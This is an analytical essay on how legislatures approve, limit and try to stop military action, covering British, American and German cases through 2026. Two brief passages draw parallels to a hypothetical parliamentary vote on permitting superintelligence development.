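In the 2013 debate on Syria, Cameron told the House that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode", and that he had explained to Obama why Britain would have to proceed in small steps. Members raised Iraq throughout the day, and one urged the House not to ignore the United Nations inspectors as it had in 2003. But the memory of Iraq does not fully explain the vote, because the Commons had overwhelmingly supported the intervention in Libya in 2011. That intervention had the backing of a Security Council resolution, while Cameron admitted that seeking one for Syria might end in a veto. Iraq had made members demand evidence and legal cover, and they had less legal cover for Syria than for Libya.

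Party tactics are a plausible explanation for Labour's part in the result. Labour had supported the Libyan operation, and Strong sees opportunism as well as memories of Iraq behind its opposition to the Syria motion. Cameron had given Labour the second vote it wanted, and the remaining differences were narrow enough for him to claim that his motion covered most of them. Labour's closing speaker argued that they were substantial, because Labour's terms would have required the government to meet a stated standard of evidence and every member of the Security Council to take a public position. Labour could have had good reasons for a vote that also helped it.

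Labour needed votes from the government's side to win. The Church Times counted 30 Conservatives who voted against the motion, and some Liberal Democrats joined them. If seven members had switched sides, Cameron would have won by one vote. The Institute for Government notes that the government lost despite whipping the vote, and the next day SIPRI (2013), a peace research institute in Stockholm, called the result a surprise.

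The debate also shows many signs of weak preparation. The motion on the printed order paper was missing a few words, so members had to collect a corrected copy. Labour's amendment had arrived only that morning, and backbenchers had five minutes each to speak. One member thought Cameron had recalled the House to provide cover for strikes that weekend. Cameron answered that no strikes could happen before the second vote, which left others wondering why they had to vote at all.

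Cameron's answers about the purpose of the strikes were no more satisfying. Jack Straw, the former foreign secretary, cited a letter from America's top general, who had estimated that fully dealing with Syria's chemical weapons would take thousands of ground troops and $1 billion a month. Cameron replied that he was proposing something much smaller but did not want to list targets. When another member asked whether military action would shorten the civil war, he said he could not promise that it would.

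The promise of a second vote helped Cameron with some members and hurt him with others. One Conservative who had expected to oppose Cameron said the promise would help him decide, and another said he would vote for the motion only because of it. But Sarah Wollaston, also a Conservative, voted against the motion, arguing that its many unobjectionable statements would draw the House toward military action by having it accept in advance that such action was lawful.

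The margin was 13 votes, so any of these causes could have been decisive, and counting votes cannot show which one was. The government could most easily have corrected its weak preparation. If Cameron had waited a few days for the inspectors' findings, Labour would have found it harder to refuse him, but he was trying to keep up with an American timetable, as Labour complained.

### Obama's request to Congress

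On 31 August, two days after the Commons vote, Barack Obama announced that he had decided to strike Syrian government targets and would ask Congress to authorize the strikes. He said he could legally act without Congress. He acknowledged that some people had advised him against asking because of the vote in Britain.

President Obama's 2013 proposal to strike Syria had early support from the Republican speaker of the House, John Boehner, and the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi. On 4 September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an authorization by 10 votes to 7. It limited the operation to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and ruled out ground troops for combat. But many members of Congress heard during the recess from constituents who opposed another war, and press counts of members' declared positions pointed to defeat in the House.

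On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria place its chemical weapons under international control, and Syria accepted. The next day Obama asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove and destroy the weapons, and neither chamber held a floor vote on the use of force.

Obama's supporters credited the threat of strikes for Syria's agreement to give up its chemical weapons. His critics thought Russia had rescued him from a defeat in Congress. Both could be right, because Syria had reason to fear an attack even while Congress looked likely to reject one. No one can know whether Obama would have obeyed a refusal, because he withdrew his request before either chamber voted. Legislators influenced the decision while avoiding a recorded floor vote on it.

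Democrats who opposed Obama did not have to worry about removing him, because an American president serves a fixed term and cannot ask Congress for a confidence vote. Refusal would weaken him and damage his threat of force, which worried some Democrats, but it would not bring an early election or a Republican administration.

### What made refusal possible

| | Forces when the question arose | Government's survival | Position of the main opposition | Result |
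|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2001 | Not yet sent | Formally at stake | Supported the mission, voted no because of the confidence vote | Approved, 336 to 326 |
| Britain, 2003 | About 45,000 deployed | Blair ready to resign | Voted with the government | Approved, 412 to 149 |
| Britain, 2013 | Not committed | Not at stake | Voted against | Refused, 272 to 285 |
| United States, 2013 | Warships in range, no strikes | Not at stake | Leaders in favor, many members against | No floor vote |

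Britain's House of Commons refused to back military action in Syria in 2013, when no troops were waiting, the government would survive a defeat, and the governing side was divided. But a divided majority is not enough to block a war. In the 2003 Iraq vote, Blair faced a revolt more than four times as large as the one among Cameron's Conservatives, and he won comfortably with opposition votes. Cameron lost because a small revolt coincided with a hostile opposition. A rule that relies on the legislature to say no therefore relies heavily on the opposition party, which may support a war out of conviction or because it doesn't want to look weak.

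Having troops already in place makes it harder for Parliament to vote against military action, but not impossible, as the Iraq Inquiry accepted. In 2003 the troops mattered because Blair could describe a vote against him as a retreat. A prime minister with no forces in the region could not have made that argument. In 2013 Cameron could warn only that doing nothing would encourage Assad.

This pressure differs from the others because leaders can choose whether to put their own survival at stake. One possible remedy is a free vote, in which the whips leave members to decide for themselves. By convention, British parties allow free votes on matters of conscience but not on party policy, and the Institute for Government asks which category the use of force belongs to. White (2024), in *Strengthening democratic control of UK war powers*, argues that involving Parliament more would not necessarily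 improve decisions, because the cabinet dominates the Commons. He wants members to receive enough information that their constituents will expect them to judge for themselves instead of following the party line. That would help undecided members, but it would have done little for Veit and his colleagues, who already knew what they thought of the war in Afghanistan.

Free votes would also have drawbacks. Allies find it hard to plan with a government that cannot predict its own parliament, as Schröder argued. A government that loses a major vote on war may also be too weak to govern, even if it has not called the vote a question of confidence. And parties exist partly so that voters know what they are choosing, which would be harder if 600 legislators each voted on their own judgment.

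A vote on superintelligence could come under similar pressure even with no soldiers deployed. A government might let companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and let pension funds invest in them, before it asked for consent. It could then argue that a no vote would crash the economy, much as Blair argued that one would mean retreat. A prime minister could also tie approval to a budget or a confidence vote, and members who thought the project too dangerous might let it proceed to keep their party in power.

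## What a yes permits and for how long

A legislature that approves military action can specify the enemy, the territory, the number of troops and an end date, or leave these to the executive. American authorizations since 2001 have left most of them open. German mandates fix nearly all of them, and the British House of Commons has limited where British forces may fight without setting an end date. These differences matter most years later, when the executive wants to do something that legislators did not have in mind when they voted.

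### The 2001 authorization

On 14 September 2001, three days after al-Qaida's attacks, the Senate passed an AUMF by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. Its single operative sentence authorizes the president to use force against "those nations, organizations, or persons he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, and against anyone who harbored them. It names no country or group and sets no end date. Barbara Lee, who cast the only vote against it, warned of an open-ended war with "neither an exit strategy nor a focused target".

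Congress did insist on one limit, which was that the president could use force only against those responsible for 11 September. The White House had asked for the power to pre-empt any future terrorism. But the words "he determines" let the president judge who was responsible, and government lawyers later read the statute as also covering "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in it. They took the idea from the law of war, under which a group that joins a fight becomes a party to it.

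This reading extended the statute to groups that did not exist in 2001, such as al-Qaida's Yemeni branch and al-Shabaab in Somalia. The Islamic State group was a harder case because, although it had grown out of al-Qaida's branch in Iraq, al-Qaida's leaders disowned it in February 2014 and the two were fighting each other in Syria. Barack Obama's administration argued that American forces had been fighting the group under the 2001 statute for years, and that the statute still covered it despite its quarrel with al-Qaida's leaders. By the end of 2016, the administration said it was using force under the statute in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

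The argument has some merit, since an enemy could otherwise escape the law by splitting or changing its name. Congress also knew about these campaigns and funded them. It even wrote "associated forces" into the military detention rules in a defense act signed in December 2011, though it said it did not intend to limit or expand the president's authority.

In February 2015 Obama asked Congress for a narrower authorization against the Islamic State group, with a three-year limit and restrictions on ground combat. Neither chamber voted on it. Some members thought the draft too loose and others too tight, and Congress could leave the new war undecided because the campaign was continuing under the 2001 statute.

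*Delegating War Powers*, a law review article, finds that for every major American war of the past sixty years, from Vietnam to the invasion of Iraq, Congress passed a statute that left the president to decide whether to start the war. Such delegations were rare and narrow in the country's early history and became accepted practice only in the Cold War. The article concludes that how Congress authorizes force matters as much as whether it does, which reformers focused on getting a vote can easily miss.

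### The Iraq authorization and its repeal

The Iraq authorization of October 2002 passed the House by 296 to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23. It allowed the president to use the armed forces "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" to defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq", and to enforce United Nations resolutions on Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government fell in April 2003 and American troops left the country in December 2011, but the statute had no end date and remained in force. In 2014 the Obama administration cited it as a further basis for fighting the Islamic State group.

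On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who ran the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad, near Baghdad's airport. Donald Trump's administration told Congress that the strike rested on the president's constitutional powers and on the 2002 statute, which it said the United States had long used against threats coming from Iraq, where militias backed by Iran were attacking Americans. Officials had earlier suggested that the 2001 statute might cover Iran, because of contacts between Iran and some al-Qaida members, but Anderson notes that the administration did not rely on that theory for Soleimani. The argument it did use was hardly closer to what Congress had debated, which was the threat posed by Saddam's Iraq. Seventeen years after that vote, the executive cited it to justify killing a general from Iran, a country Saddam had fought for eight years.

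The strike gave new energy to attempts at repeal:

| Date | Chamber | Vote for repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2020 | House | 236 to 166 |
| 17 June 2021 | House | 268 to 161 |
| 29 March 2023 | Senate | 66 to 30 |
| December 2025 | Both, within the annual defense act | Signed by Trump on 18 December |

Unfinished bills die when a Congress ends, every two years, and the first three votes took place in three different Congresses. So although each chamber had voted for repeal by 2023, the statute remained law until both passed repeal in the same Congress. The defense act also repealed the 1991 Gulf War authorization, which had been law for almost 35 years.

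Repealing an authorization is harder than letting it expire because its opponents have to pass a new law. The repeal has to get through both chambers, usually with 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the president who would lose the power can veto it. The authorization's defenders can keep it by winning at any one of these stages. If it expires on a fixed date, the president and his allies have to pass a law to keep it. An old authorization also seems harmless while nobody uses it, so party leaders give their time to other bills. Once a president uses it, a vote for repeal looks like a vote against him and the operation.

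Congress can put end dates in its authorizations of force, as it did for the marines in Lebanon in 1983. The usual objections are that the enemy learns how long to hold out and that a deadlocked Congress might let an authorization lapse while troops are in combat. Both are real drawbacks, although Congress could reduce them by voting on renewal well before the date.

Repeal may also come too late or change little. Congress repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in January 1971, but Richard Nixon continued the war in Vietnam for two more years, relying on his powers as commander in chief. Trump attacked Iran only ten weeks after the repeal of the 2002 authorization. The repeal took away one argument his lawyers might have used but did not prevent the war.

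### Reading a German mandate

Germany has soldiers in Iraq too, under a mandate that leaves much less to the government. The cabinet's request, the Bundesregierung's *Fortsetzung des Einsatzes bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte* (2025), went to the Bundestag on 10 December 2025. Its main terms are these:

| Term | What the mandate allows |
|---|---|
| Task | Thirteen listed tasks, among them training Iraq's regular forces, air transport, reconnaissance and refueling aircraft of the coalition against the Islamic State group |
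| Area | Training anywhere in Iraq; refueling also in neighboring states whose governments agree; flights on NATO's AWACS radar planes only over Iraq, in NATO members' airspace or in international airspace |
| Troop ceiling | 500, which the government may exceed temporarily during relocations, rotations and emergencies |
| Budget | About €109 million, of which about €100 million falls in 2026 |
| End date | 31 January 2027 at the latest |

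The permission ends earlier if Iraq's government withdraws its consent. A footnote excludes units of the Popular Mobilization Forces, an umbrella group of mostly Shiite militias, from the training. The mandate also covers German soldiers on exchange with other countries' forces in these operations.

Even this text is partly open-ended. It covers the American-led Operation Inherent Resolve or any "security cooperation" that succeeds it, which the governments involved were still negotiating. The Bundestag therefore approved an operation that did not yet exist, much as "associated forces" brought in enemies that did not yet exist. But the government could send no more than about 500 soldiers to the new operation and would have to ask the Bundestag again within a year.

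The Bundestag approved a one-year extension of Germany's military mandate in Iraq on 29 January 2026, three days before the new term began (Rudaw, *Germany's Bundestag approves one-year extension of military mandate in Iraq*, 2026). Nine members spoke before the roll call (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2026). In the budget committee, the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had the support of the Greens, who were in opposition.

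Members of the Bundestag cannot amend a deployment request, so anyone willing to train Iraqi soldiers but unwilling to refuel other countries' warplanes had to accept or reject both. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in 1994 that parliament may refuse a deployment but not order one, and that the planning belongs to the government. Members who want changes must therefore bargain before the cabinet decides, or obtain promises alongside the text. Such promises can last for decades. Germany has had troops in Kosovo since 1999, and a Bundestag committee report (2026) on the latest renewal shows that a declaration the foreign minister made to the committee in June 2000 still applies.

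The Parliamentary Participation Act also lets the Bundestag revoke its consent at any time, which obliges the government to bring the soldiers home. Recall is much easier than an American repeal because it takes an ordinary majority in one chamber and nobody can veto it, but the Bundestag has never used it. A chancellor normally commands a majority there, so a recall against the government's wishes would need votes from the governing parties. As with repeal, opponents of a mission have to assemble a majority to end it early, whereas the government has to assemble one to extend it past its end date.

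### Renewal as scrutiny or routine

German governments have had little trouble getting parliamentary approval for deployments abroad. The Bundestag's *Thema Bundeswehreinsatz im Ausland im BT* (2018), a table of parliamentary records, lists 188 government requests between the 1994 judgment and July 2018. The Bundestag approved 187, and the other never reached a final vote.

Most of these votes now concern missions already under way. The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2016), counted 22 approvals of deployments and 19 renewals between the 1994 judgment and the Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005. From then until March 2016 it counted 18 approvals and 90 renewals. The service's update (2021) counted 167 renewals from 1991 to May 2021.

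The debates are short. Hausding (2026), in *Letztmalige Verlängerung des Bundeswehreinsatzes im Libanon*, a preview on the Bundestag's website, listed thirty minutes and a vote for the final renewal of the Lebanon mission in June 2026. Hausding's October preview of a vote on South Sudan and November preview of a vote on the naval operation enforcing the Libya arms embargo listed the same time. The law requires even less, since the act lets unchanged renewals go through the simplified procedure for minor missions.

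Legislators may be paying attention even when a debate is short. Half an hour may be enough for a mission of a few dozen soldiers, and a renewal can also wind a mission down. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* (2026) describes a Lebanon request that allowed up to 300 soldiers until the end of 2026 and then up to 80 for six months to close the mission.

Afghanistan is a better test, because it was Germany's longest and deadliest combat mission and the Bundestag voted on it about once a year. Gerhard Schröder had staked his chancellorship on the first mandate. Members approved a second on 22 December 2001, by 538 to 35, which let up to 1,200 soldiers join the international force in Kabul for six months. As the force spread to the north of the country and the fighting grew worse, the government had to ask the Bundestag for more troops and a wider area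 of operations. The troop ceiling reached 5,350 in February 2010, when 111 members voted against and 46 abstained.

The votes forced the government to state publicly how many soldiers it wanted and where they would go, and kept it from expanding the mission quietly. The government could still choose the timing. In October 2008 it asked for 14 months instead of the usual 12, so that the next renewal would fall after the September 2009 election.

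The renewals were less useful for finding out how the war was going. On 4 September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz called in an American air strike on two fuel trucks that the Taliban had hijacked. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. The government at first gave the public an incomplete account, and the defense minister at the time of the strike resigned from the cabinet in November. On 3 December his successor, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, told the Bundestag that the strike had not been militarily appropriate, reversing his earlier judgment. The Bundestag renewed the mandate the same day by 445 to 105, before its defense committee had begun a formal inquiry into the strike.

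Party politics explains much of this. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had all asked for the mission's renewal while in office. For them, voting no would have meant disowning their own earlier decisions and abandoning allies in the field. Most of the opposition therefore came from the Left party and, after 2017, from the Alternative for Germany.

The American withdrawal, not a Bundestag vote, determined when Germany's mission in Afghanistan ended. On 25 March 2021 the Bundestag extended the mandate to 31 January 2022, by 432 votes to 176. Three weeks later Joe Biden announced that American forces would leave, NATO followed, and the last German soldiers flew out on 29 June. The United States had kept troops there for the same twenty years under a 2001 authorization that Congress never had to renew. Renewal gave Germans a limit on troop numbers and a yearly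 public accounting, but it made no visible difference to whether the troops stayed.

### Iraq but not Syria

The British House of Commons limited its approval by territory. On 26 September 2014 it voted 524 to 43 for air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq. The Iraqi government had asked for help, which gave the operation a clear legal basis, but David Cameron was cautious because he had lost a vote on Syria a year earlier. Under his motion, the government would not send troops into ground combat, and any proposal to strike in Syria "would be subject to a separate vote in Parliament".

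This limit was a military handicap because the Islamic State group held territory on both sides of the border and ran its operations from Raqqa, in Syria. British aircraft could attack its fighters in Iraq but not its headquarters. Allies carried out the strikes in Syria, with some help from British exchange pilots.

The government returned to the Commons 14 months later. By then ISIL had killed 130 people in Paris, and the United Nations Security Council had called on states to take all necessary measures against it. On 2 December 2015, after a debate of more than ten hours, the Commons approved air strikes "exclusively against ISIL in Syria" by 397 to 223. Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, opposed the strikes but allowed his party a free vote, and 66 Labour members supported the government. British aircraft bombed an oil field in eastern Syria within hours.

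The second motion drew 223 votes against, five times as many as in 2014, so the vote was a decision on a different question and not a formality. Members would have had no second vote if the first motion had authorized force against the group wherever it operated, as the American reading of the 2001 statute did. But the first motion's limit held only because Cameron chose to respect it. Neither motion set an end date, and British aircraft were still striking the group in Syria in January 2026, more than ten years after the second vote.

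### Limits on a permission to build

A legislature could approve superintelligence in a single sentence, as Congress authorized military force in 2001, and leave the executive to determine which developers and systems the sentence covered. Permission for one company's "model and its successors" would work like "associated forces", because each new system descends from an earlier one and the last might have little in common with the one legislators discussed. A permission could instead set terms roughly equivalent to those of a German mandate, naming the developer and the purpose, listing the sites, capping the computing power and ending on a fixed date.

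An end date, however, limits only the work a developer has yet to do, because a finished model would outlast it. A time limit would therefore be useful mainly before the system existed, with each renewal covering only the next step in capability. Legislators would also face the habit of renewal that developed over Afghanistan. After several approvals, members who had voted yes would find it awkward to vote no, and they might approve the next stage before the inquiry into the last accident had started.

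## What happens when the executive goes ahead anyway

When a president fights a war that Congress has not approved, Congress can order him to stop or refuse to fund the war, and opponents can sue. Opponents of the war with Iran tried all three in 2026. By early December, nine months after the first strikes, none had ended the war, although talks on cutting off funding were continuing.

### The order no president could veto

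In 1973, Congress wanted a way to stop a war without the president's agreement. Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to remove forces from unauthorized hostilities "if the Congress so directs by concurrent resolution". The president cannot veto a concurrent resolution, so a simple majority in each chamber would be enough.

Ten years later the Supreme Court decided an immigration case that put this in doubt. Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and the immigration authorities had let him remain. The House reversed their decision under a statute that allowed either chamber of Congress to do so by its own vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White, who dissented, warned that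 the ruling would doom similar provisions in nearly 200 other statutes, including the War Powers Resolution.

No court has ruled on section 5(c) itself. *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*, a memo to journalists from the advocacy group Demand Progress, argues that it survives *Chadha*. Its argument is that the House in *Chadha* was taking back a power that Congress had lent to the executive, whereas a president never had the power to start a war with Iran, so Congress has nothing to take back. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* cites the law professor Michael Glennon's view that the Supreme Court could distinguish war powers from immigration, but doubts that it will do so soon. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the justices also upheld a ruling against a veto that both chambers exercised together, so requiring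 both chambers to vote does not save section 5(c). The memo's argument also assumes that the war was unlawful from the start, which the president denies and a vote of Congress cannot settle.

Congress partly repaired the damage in 1983 with a compromise that gave joint resolutions a fast track in the Senate (Anderson 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*). Ten days after introducing one, a senator can force a vote on taking it out of committee, and opponents cannot use a filibuster, prolonged debate that normally takes 60 votes to end. The House did not adopt the same procedure. A speaker who supports a war can keep a joint resolution off the floor, so the war's opponents in the House still rely on concurrent resolutions. The two chambers therefore often vote on different measures, and neither measure passes both.

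Before 2026, the House had passed three concurrent resolutions under section 5(c), on Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020. All three went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and stayed there. In the Somali case, Congress passed a limited authorization the next day. The other two apparently did not qualify for the fast procedure because they used verbs other than section 5(c)'s "remove".

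### Two vetoes and the votes needed to override them

Joint resolutions got further. In the spring of 2019 both chambers voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, the Senate by 54 to 46 and the House by 247 to 175. Donald Trump vetoed the resolution on 16 April. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, and the Senate's vote on 2 May, 53 to 45, fell 13 short. In early 2020, after the killing of Qassem Soleimani, both chambers passed a joint resolution against hostilities with Iran, the Senate by 55 to 45 and the House by 227 to 186. Trump vetoed it on 6 May, and the Senate's override vote the next day, 49 to 44, also fell 13 short.

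If every member votes, overriding a veto to stop a war takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. The president can therefore continue with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators. His own party almost always has that many members in at least one chamber. If he needed prior consent, he would have to win a majority in both chambers to start the same war, so 218 representatives or 51 senators could refuse him. A tie would also defeat the authorization, as it did when the House voted on the air strikes over Kosovo.

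In June 2026, the House voted 215 to 208 in support of ending the Iran war, and the Senate voted 50 to 48. Those totals were 67 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 16 short in the Senate. If the war had needed approval from Congress before it began, and members had divided the same way, it could not have begun.

That second comparison overstates the value of prior consent, though. Before June, seven joint resolutions against the war had failed in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions had failed in the House, mostly along party lines. If Congress had been asked in February, when the war was new and Trump's party controlled both chambers, it might well have approved the war. Prior consent would have let a majority refuse, but opponents had no majority until May.

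### The votes of 2026

Opposition in Congress grew as the war continued past day 60 and became less popular. Several Republican legislators had also lost primaries to challengers backed by Trump, which, according to Anderson, helped persuade a handful of members to change position. On 19 May the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take a joint resolution out of committee. The next day, Republican leaders in the House postponed a vote they seemed likely to lose on a concurrent resolution.

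They lost the vote on 3 June, when the House adopted H.Con.Res. 86. It directed Trump to remove American forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or its allies and partners from imminent attack. The Senate adopted it on 23 June, with four Republicans voting in favor, one Democrat voting against and two Republicans absent. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, called it the first time both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities. That is true only of concurrent resolutions, since both chambers had also passed the joint resolutions of 2019 and 2020.

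Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless". A White House official gave three reasons for ignoring it, according to Zengerle and to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The first was that the resolution had no force of law because it did not go to the president, which is the usual reading of *Chadha*. The second was that it had passed only because Republicans were absent. The arithmetic is correct, since two more votes against would have produced a tie, but that is no reason to disregard the result. The third was that there were no hostilities to end, because they had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April, as Trump had told Congress in his letter of 1 May. American aircraft had since struck the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas, on 7 May. Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026) reports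 that an American official said at the time that the strikes did not restart the war.

In June the White House told Congress that there was nothing to stop. In July Trump declared the ceasefire "over", restored the naval blockade and resumed the bombing. Just Security infers that the administration was treating the new strikes as a separate conflict with its own 60-day limit.

Opponents kept bringing resolutions:

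| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | For and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | House | H.Con.Res. 86 | 215 to 208 | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate | H.Con.Res. 86 | 50 to 48 | Passed |
| 23 July | House | H.Con.Res. 89 | 214 to 208 | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | A similar resolution | 47 to 49 | Failed |
| 15 September | House | H.Con.Res. 93 | 220 to 204 | Passed |
| 24 September | Senate | H.Con.Res. 89 | 49 to 50 | Failed |
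| 19 November | Senate | H.Con.Res. 93 | 48 to 51 | Failed |

The White House defended the war on its merits as well as on procedure. In a 23 July statement quoted in Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026), it claimed a constitutional power to defend Americans from "the danger posed by the Iranian regime" and to keep Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. In the November debate, Republican senator Tim Sheehy called the conflict "a war of necessity" and argued that Iran could cut off much of the world's energy supply if it controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

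That debate took place 16 days after the midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. According to IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026), Senator Tammy Baldwin said the war had killed 23 Americans and cost at least $47 billion. The outgoing Senate still rejected the resolution. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the previous one in September, voted against it, and a Democrat was absent. Had both voted for it, the resolution would still have failed on a tie.

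Voters changed the majority in both chambers, largely over the Iran war, but the president could still veto any law to end it. The veto would stand if more than a third of either chamber voted to sustain it. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects the Democrats to have comfortable majorities, but too few senators to end a filibuster alone and far fewer than two thirds of the seats in either chamber.

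### What a resolution can do without the force of law

Anderson argues that H.Con.Res. 86 still has legal consequences, because the executive's own theory of presidential power depends on how Congress behaves. Government lawyers point to two centuries in which presidents used force without approval and Congress mostly put up with it. They treat this history as a "gloss" on the Constitution, a long practice that helps show what an unclear text permits. By that reasoning, a clear objection from Congress should count against the president. The executive has also cited non-binding resolutions as evidence of consent to military operations, so it is awkward for its lawyers to dismiss one that objects.

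The argument also relies on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has taken no position, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Just Security places Trump in this last category. Jackson's word "implied" supports the argument because it suggests that Congress's will can count even without a statute.

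The framework restrains a president only if someone applies it, and government lawyers can apply it and reach the opposite conclusion. They could also point out that the Senate rejected three later resolutions, and argue that the June resolution concerned an earlier round of fighting. Opponents can answer that declining to repeat an instruction does not withdraw it. A judge could settle the dispute if one agreed to hear the case.

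Anderson suggested that Congress could strengthen such a resolution by stating that the war had passed the 60-day limit, creating fast procedures for later funding votes, or authorizing a lawsuit in Congress's own name. The House text that the Senate adopted only directed the removal of forces.

### Why American courts decline

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete personal injury. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that individual members of Congress lack standing when they complain only that Congress as a whole has lost power. The appeals court in *Campbell v. Clinton* applied this to the 31 members who sued over Kosovo, reasoning that they did not need a judge because Congress could have forbidden the war, refused to fund it or impeached the president. This reasoning would fit 2026 less well than Kosovo. The House had voted against withdrawing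 from the Kosovo war, but in 2026 the president continued a war after majorities of both chambers had voted to end it.

Judges have also dismissed war powers suits as unripe, meaning the dispute has not developed far enough for a court to decide. The idea comes from *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), a case about ending a defense treaty with Taiwan. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that courts should wait until Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse". In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), 54 members of Congress sued to stop the Gulf War before it began. The judge was prepared to accept that an offensive on that scale would need Congress's approval, but he would not act until a majority of Congress had taken a position. H.Con.Res. 86 comes close to meeting that condition.

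The third obstacle is the political question doctrine, under which courts leave an issue to the elected branches if the Constitution assigns it to them or if judges have no usable legal standard for deciding it. The judge in *Lowry v. Reagan* applied the doctrine to the meaning of "hostilities". The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had passed a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth, and the State Department refused to apply it. Lower courts called this a political question, but the Supreme Court held that judges must decide whether a statute is constitutional even when the answer affects foreign policy.

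That helps plaintiffs who rely on the 60-day limit, which is also a statute, but it has changed little in practice. In 2016 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Nathan Smith, an army captain who argued that the campaign against the Islamic State group had exceeded the limit. She found that he lacked standing and that the case raised political questions despite *Zivotofsky*, and an appeals court later dismissed it as moot. *Zivotofsky* itself returned to the Supreme Court in 2015, and the justices struck down the passport statute because the president alone may recognize foreign governments. A war powers suit that got past all the obstacles to a ruling could end the same way, and the executive's theory would then have the Court's approval.

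One legislator, Representative Elizabeth Holtzman, did briefly win in court. In July 1973 a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled for her and several air force officers and ordered an end to the bombing of Cambodia. Higher courts blocked the order, and the bombing continued until a deadline set by Congress.

The lawsuit against the Iran war reached a federal court in Washington on 24 September 2026, the day of the Senate's second failed vote since June. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) reports that NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, asked a judge to declare the war illegal because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The plaintiffs are not legislators, so *Raines* does not rule them out, but they must show an injury that a court can recognize. They also rely on the Constitution, whereas the *Zivotofsky* ruling concerned a statute.

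Representative John Larson announced a suit after the ceasefire collapsed, according to his office, but *Campbell* dismissed a suit by individual members for lack of standing. Gregory Meeks, the sponsor of H.Con.Res. 86, proposed that the House instruct its speaker to sue. That suit would have a better chance, because the Supreme Court has suggested that a whole chamber may have standing where single members do not. The speaker was a Republican ally of Trump, but from January a Democratic majority could authorize the suit by itself, and the president could not veto it.

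### Refusing the money

The Constitution forbids the executive to draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. In June 1973, Congress used this power against the bombing of Cambodia by attaching a ban to a spending bill. Nixon vetoed the bill, and the House failed to override him. But government funding was about to run out at the end of the fiscal year, and Nixon accepted a ban that took effect on 15 August. The bombing stopped that day, about six weeks after he signed.

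A ban on spending is a law, so a president can veto it. It works when it is part of a larger bill that he needs more than he objects to the ban. After the Yemen veto of 2019, the same coalition in Congress put limits on certain activities into later defense acts, and Trump signed them to get the other money and powers they contained. A majority in either chamber can also refuse to pass a spending bill, but that closes much of the government while the armed forces keep operating with the weapons and fuel they already have.

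Both options were under consideration in December 2026. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and Republicans needed some Democratic votes in the Senate to extend it. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) describes a draft by Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine that would bar money for force against Iran until Congress authorized it. In return, Democrats would approve billions of dollars to replenish the Pentagon's weapons. The explicit ban matters because Bill Clinton's lawyers treated a spending act as permission to continue the war in Kosovo.

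ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026) reported on 5 December that the talks were continuing and that some Republicans were interested, including Senator Josh Hawley, who called the proposal "pretty sensible". The draft would still allow defensive operations, intelligence work and the evacuation of citizens, but the administration would have to notify Congress of defensive operations within three days. It would also cut off money for the blockade, which Trump had shown little willingness to end. Because he had repeatedly described the whole war as defensive, the administration could sign the ban and then dispute what counts as "defensive", much as earlier presidents had disputed the meaning of "hostilities".

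Democrats disagreed about how far to press. Representatives Ro Khanna and Yassamin Ansari promised to oppose any funding bill without a ban on offensive operations. Rosa DeLauro, who was expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January, replied that "shutting the government down does not end the war". Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, said he would not support any limit on the president.

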